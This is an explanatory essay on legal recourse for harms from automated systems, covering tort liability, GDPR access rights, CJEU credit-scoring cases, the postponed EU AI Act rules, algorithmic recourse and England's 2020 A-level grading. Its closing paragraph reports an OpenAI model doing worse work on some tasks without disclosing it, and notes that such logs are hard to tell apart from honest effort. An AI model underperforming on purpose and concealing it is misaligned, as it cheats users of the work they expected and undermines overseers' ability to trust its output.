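Some people conclude that the law has to deal with such risks before a system is released, through licences, required tests and independent audits. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, describes an article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. The case for regulating before release is strong when the harm is irreversible or the company can't pay. A rule against releasing the model without the $50 million safeguard works as well on a poor company as on a rich one.

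But the regulator has to know which safeguard to require. Weil says even the leading companies don't really know how to build safe systems, and he would rather give them a reason to find out. Rules also go out of date quickly. An article in Lawfare gives the example of a rule that requires audits only for models above a certain size, which would miss smaller models that later became just as dangerous. And a company that obeys the rules pays nothing for the risk that remains.

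Weil doesn't oppose rules, as long as they don't block lawsuits the way FDA approval blocked Charles Riegel's. Lawmakers can prevent this by stating in the law that people can still sue. Shavell considered compulsory insurance, minimum assets, safety regulation and criminal penalties. He found a weakness in each and suggested that a combination would be best.

Liability and prior control can also strengthen each other. A rule that makes companies keep test records gives injured people evidence, and a company's breach of a safety rule can help them win their case under the new European directive. Lawsuits, in turn, expose faults that regulators didn't think to test for. Insurers have sometimes developed a safety measure and then lobbied governments to require it, as they did with airbags.

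Neither is enough on its own for the largest risks. If a licensing rule cut the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster to 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would still be $100 million, but the company's expected liability would be only $1 million. The company would have little financial reason to reduce the risk further unless it also faced something like Weil's damages or Trout's fee.

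## How much transparency does recourse need?

Courts, insurers and regulators can make a company pay for the risks it creates only if somebody finds out what its AI system did. Recourse therefore needs some transparency, but mostly about ordinary facts, such as whether a debt was recorded in the wrong person's file. The person who complains rarely has to understand the model.

### What each step requires

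The courier's complaint would need different facts at each step, and different people would have to know them.

| Step | Fact needed | Who must have it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learns of the harm | A model scored her, and her file contains a €3,000 debt | The courier | Notice, and a copy of her data |
| She complains | Which firm produced the score, and who hears complaints about it | The courier | Notice |
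| Someone hears her | Why the bank refused her | The courier and the ombudsman | A statement of reasons |
| | Which data went into the model, which version ran and what score came out | The ombudsman | Logs |
| She gets a remedy | What she would have scored without the debt | The ombudsman, perhaps with an expert's help | A rerun of the same version of the model |
| The provider corrects the fault | How the debt got into her file, and whose files have the same mistake | The firm's engineers, and an auditor who checks their work | Matching records, and sometimes the model's inner workings |
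| Other people decide whether to trust the bank | How complaints end | The public | Published decisions |

Everything the courier has to know would fit in a short letter, and an expert can rerun the model without understanding it. If the model gives 540 with the debt and 630 without it, the ombudsman knows that the courier was refused the loan because of the mistake. But the firm must have kept the version that scored her, because rerunning a newer one would only show how she would be scored now.

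Recourse for other harms requires other facts. The insulin app's user, for example, needs a record of how the app calculated his dose. A court can order the company to disclose that record, but only if the company kept one.

### The right to see data and reasons

EU data protection law already entitles the courier to most of what she needs. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she can ask any organisation whether it is processing data about her, and get a copy of that data. If it makes automated decisions about her, it must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

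Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

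Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to do business with someone. The courier's bank rejects everyone who scores below 600, so she probably has these rights against the scoring firm directly, even if the bank argues that no machine decided alone because a loan officer refused her.

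In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what such a firm has to disclose. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the assessment. The firm went to court, claiming that the details were a trade secret.

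In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the firm hadn't explained enough. The firm had told the woman little more than that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight. The ruling became final, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the firm had already done its duty. The woman challenged the city's decision in court. The court appointed an expert, who thought she should get the formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the answer. The court also noticed that the information the firm had sent her showed very good credit.

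The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a short and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this. It could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm believes an answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much she can see. Austria can't simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision.

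This division is sensible because the woman gets what a layperson can use, and a court can examine the rest. The firm's contradictory answer also shows why somebody has to be able to check explanations. She knew the operator had refused her, so she could see that something was wrong, but she couldn't find out what by reading the explanation more carefully.

The value of her right to an explanation also depended on what recourse she had when the firm didn't comply. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling and the CJEU's, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Few people would pursue a case that long over a €10 phone contract.

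The right to a copy of her data is more useful to the courier than the right to an explanation. She might learn from an explanation only that unpaid debts lower a score, which she could have guessed. Her data would show a debt she doesn't recognise, and she could then demand a correction and claim compensation. The CJEU pointed out that people use this right of access to check that their data is accurate. She has to think of asking for the copy, though. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions without being asked, but companies often do so in a privacy notice that hardly anyone reads.

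### What the EU postponed

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't help much when a person actually weighs the score before deciding. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by letting people demand an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems as the basis for a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* adds that this applies even if a human was involved, and that the duty falls on the organisation using the system. In the courier's case that is the bank, which would rely on instructions from the scoring firm. Article 85 lets anyone who believes a company has broken the Act complain to the supervising authority.

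Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a week earlier an amendment came into force that postponed much of the Act. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the main rules on high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

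The amendment did not change Articles 85 and 86, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that it doesn't change the dates of obligations it doesn't address. Formally, then, the courier has had her right to an explanation since August. But the postponed rules include the ones this right depends on, which require companies to keep logs, give the organisations that use their systems enough information to interpret the output, and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

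A bank could even argue that Article 86 currently covers no systems. The EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so arguably no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The argument has some force, and courts will have to decide whether it is right.

The Act will apply to a high-risk system on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply. If the scoring firm keeps its present design, the bank may never have to give the courier an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR would still protect her.

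It would have been better to require notice and logs before granting a right to an explanation. They are probably among the cheaper duties in the Act, and without them the right mostly benefits people who already suspect something. Since August, companies may have to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert*. This doesn't help the courier, because she never interacted with the scoring model.

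The amendment did strengthen complaints about some systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as those in very large online platforms and search engines. It can act on an Article 85 complaint by ordering the company to provide access and explanations, requiring it to keep its data, and inspecting its premises. It can also fine a company for a misleading answer. These powers would make the office harder to mislead than an ombudsman who depends on officials' goodwill. But the fines go to the EU budget, not to the person who complained, and the office can close a case by accepting the company's promises.

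### Recording the use of AI

A right to an explanation doesn't help if nobody recorded that AI was involved. In February 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, began investigating how outside experts use AI when they evaluate applications for EU funding. A Polish company had complained about the evaluation of its proposal (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning AI use in evaluation of EU funding proposals*, 2026). The company alleged that the experts had used other companies' AI systems in a way that made the process unfair (The Brussels Times, *EU Ombudsman probes risks of AI use in funding proposals evaluation*, 2026). Anjinho asked the European Commission and its funding agency which rules applied to the experts and whether they had to disclose their use of AI.

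In October the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission to improve how it records the use of AI in evaluation (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation*, 2026). An expert who pasted a proposal into a chatbot and one who spent a day reading it can submit reports that look much the same, so without a record the applicant can only guess from the style. A note of which tool the expert used, and for what, wouldn't prove that an evaluation was unfair, but an investigator could use it to decide what to check.

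Such a record depends on the experts' honesty, and those who break the rules have the most reason to leave things out. The Commission could offer its own AI tool that logs each use automatically. Some experts would still use other tools, but they could no longer say they had no approved alternative.

### Advice on getting a different result

Another kind of transparency tells people what would have changed the outcome. Computer scientists call this algorithmic recourse. If x is a person's data, f(x) is the model's score and t is the score she needs, the program looks for the new data x′ that

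minimises cost(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ t and x′ being within her reach.

The program has to leave out changes she can't make, such as becoming younger. It also needs a way to measure what each change would take, for instance in money or effort.

Suppose the scoring firm used this simple formula, with income and debts in thousands of euros:

score = 500 + 4 × yearly income + 5 × years at current address − 30 × unpaid debts

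The courier earns €25,000, has lived at her address for six years and, according to the firm, owes €3,000. Her score is 500 + 100 + 30 − 90 = 540, so she needs 60 more points.

| Change | Points gained | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|
| Pay €2,000 of the debt | 60 | €2,000 |
| Earn €15,000 more a year | 60 | 1,000 extra hours a year at €15 an hour |
| Stay at her address for 12 more years | 60 | A 12-year wait |

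The best advice the program can give her is to pay €2,000 of another woman's debt. She should get the debt deleted, which would raise her score to 630, but the program assumes her data is correct and looks only for changes she could make. Because the advice would mention the debt, she might realise that something was wrong. If raising her income had been easier, she might never have heard about it.

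The same advice would be useful to a man who really owed €3,000. He could save up, pay €2,000 and apply again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano defended algorithmic recourse in 2020 by appealing to people's ability to make long-term plans. Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, recounts their argument in *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*. They argue that people who depend on an opaque system can suffer setbacks that they neither expect nor know how to reverse, and that one setback can disrupt other parts of their lives. Whether a courier gets a van loan affects which jobs she can accept, and therefore where she can afford to live. If she knows how to reverse a refusal, she can plan again.

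The argument works only if the advice still holds when the applicant acts on it. Suppose the man takes six months to save his €2,000, and meanwhile the bank raises its threshold to 620. He now scores 600, so the bank refuses him again and he has to find about €670 more. A new version of the model could have the same effect even if the threshold stayed the same. The bank could fix this by promising to honour its advice for a year, though it would then have to make some loans it would now prefer to refuse. Without such a promise, the bank risks nothing by giving bad advice.

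Algorithmic recourse also takes the model's rule for granted. Pamuk discusses a policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025, under which an AI tool searched foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups so that the government could revoke their visas. She imagines telling a student that deleting certain phrases about Israel and Palestine would have saved the student's visa. This explanation could be accurate, and other students could act on it, but they would be censoring themselves. It gives nobody a way to ask whether the government should revoke visas over such posts.

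Pamuk objects more broadly that such advice gives power to whoever issues it. There are usually many ways to change a result, and the program shows only one or a few. If a child protection agency told parents that they could keep their child by moving house or starting therapy, they would have little choice but to obey, without knowing why these changes mattered or whether easier ones would do. The objection is weaker for a loan, since the courier could try another bank. It is still a good reason to offer this advice in addition to a right of appeal, which lets people argue that the rule or the data is wrong.

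### Justifying the decision

Pamuk and others distinguish explaining a decision, which shows how it came about, from justifying it, which shows that it was right by some outside standard. This distinction supports the stronger claim that companies and governments owe people a justification of their decisions but don't have to show them the algorithm.

One argument for this claim is that models rely heavily on proxies. A model might lower people's scores for changing their phone number often, because such people have defaulted more in the past. If the bank tells the courier this, she knows what happened but not whether it was reasonable to refuse her. "Your income wouldn't cover the repayments" would be a good reason even if the model never calculated it. Similarly, when a loan officer refuses someone, we ask for his reasons and check whether they are good and whether he applies them to everyone,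 without studying his brain.

Providers may invent acceptable reasons for their decisions. Suppose 1,000 people with incomes just under €30,000 apply for similar loans, half of them from one district. The model refuses 400 of the 500 from the district and 100 of the other 500, and the bank tells everyone it refused that their income was below €30,000. Each letter states a true fact and a plausible rule. But the bank lent to 400 people from elsewhere with similar incomes, so income can't be the whole reason. An auditor could discover this from the letters and loan records without inspecting the model, though she would still have to check whether the groups differed in a legitimate way, such as in their debts, that explained the refusals.

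Invented reasons also defeat individual complaints. If the courier proves that the debt isn't hers, the bank might answer that her income was too low anyway. The CJEU's ruling helps because it requires a firm to explain the principles it actually applied. A further rule could hold the provider to its stated reason, so that it would have to decide again without that reason if it turned out to be false. With these two protections, a justification seems enough for most people who complain. But someone needs logs to check that the stated reason is the real one.

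Each person can get a true and reasonable answer without anyone examining the system as a whole. Pamuk therefore wants officials to justify that system by explaining what they designed it to achieve, how well they trained it to do that, and who gains and loses. She is writing about governments, which answer to voters. A private bank owes the public less, but a regulator could reasonably ask it the same questions.

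### England's A-level grades

Pamuk's best example is from 2020, when the pandemic led the British government to cancel A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England. The exams regulator, Ofqual, calculated grades with a statistical method that didn't use machine learning. The method combined each school's past results with students' earlier exam results and their teachers' ranking of them.

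Suppose one in ten chemistry students at a large state school usually gets an A. This year's class has 30 students, and the teachers think six of them deserve one. If the class's earlier exam results were about as good as those of past classes, Ofqual's method gives As to roughly the top three, and the next three get Bs however good they are. Ofqual used the teachers' grades instead for very small classes, which are more common in private schools.

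Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Ofqual published its method on the day of the results. Pamuk argues that people could judge the system because they could connect the results to the government's choices, especially its wish to prevent grade inflation by keeping grades close to those of earlier years, and that a list of the variables wouldn't have been enough. After protests, the government dropped the method within days and let students have their teachers' grades. The head of Ofqual and the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education left their jobs.

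Individual appeals couldn't have achieved this. If the student ranked fourth in chemistry had asked an appeal panel whether Ofqual had applied its method correctly, the panel would have said yes. The rule itself was the problem, and people could challenge it together because they could see it.

However, the conditions were unusually good for transparency. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same day and knew roughly what their teachers had expected. The method was simple enough for journalists to explain, and ministers had to worry about voters. Refused loan applicants don't know each other, and they can't vote out a scoring firm. Publishing a method also doesn't guarantee that a better one will replace it. The teachers' grades were far higher than in previous years, which Ofqual had tried to prevent.

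### Who should see inside?

The strongest case for transparency is that recourse depends on it, because a provider that controls the facts can control the outcome of any complaint. People don't complain about systems they have never heard of, as in Pittsburgh, and a complaints body that sees only part of the evidence can approve a bad system, as the Australian ombudsman did with Robodebt.

This is a good argument, but in neither case did anyone need to see inside a model. The people of Pittsburgh needed to know that the police were using an algorithm, and the Australian ombudsman needed legal advice that any lawyer could have understood. The right answer in both cases was to give specific information to the people who could act on it. Explaining the systems' inner workings to everyone would have done little, and the experiments on explanations suggest that it might have made some people trust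 the systems more, whether or not they worked.

Pamuk warns that giving technical information only to those who can use it makes the public dependent on experts, who often work for the companies that built the systems and can choose what to emphasise. Her example is a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that estimates the risk to children whose families have been reported to the authorities. The county published much of its data and its method, and commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics review. Yet researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased against Black or poor families. No public body was responsible for settling the question, and none has. Officials haven't publicly defended the choices behind the design.

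It also matters who decides which people are "able to use" the information. If the provider decides, it can leave out its critics. University researchers revealed the Pittsburgh algorithm, and independent researchers discovered how many sepsis cases Epic's model missed. So outside researchers, as well as regulators and courts, should be able to apply for access under rules that protect personal data and trade secrets, and someone other than the provider should rule on their applications. The public could manage with less technical detail but should get more facts about what each system is for, how often it is wrong and how complaints about it end.

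A model's inner workings matter most when its inputs and outputs look normal. For example, the OpenAI model did worse work on some tasks without disclosing it, and a log of mediocre answers looks much like a log of honest effort on a hard problem. Specialists at the developer, a regulator or an independent laboratory may have to study the model itself to tell the difference. The customer who received the mediocre work couldn't do this, however much the developer published.
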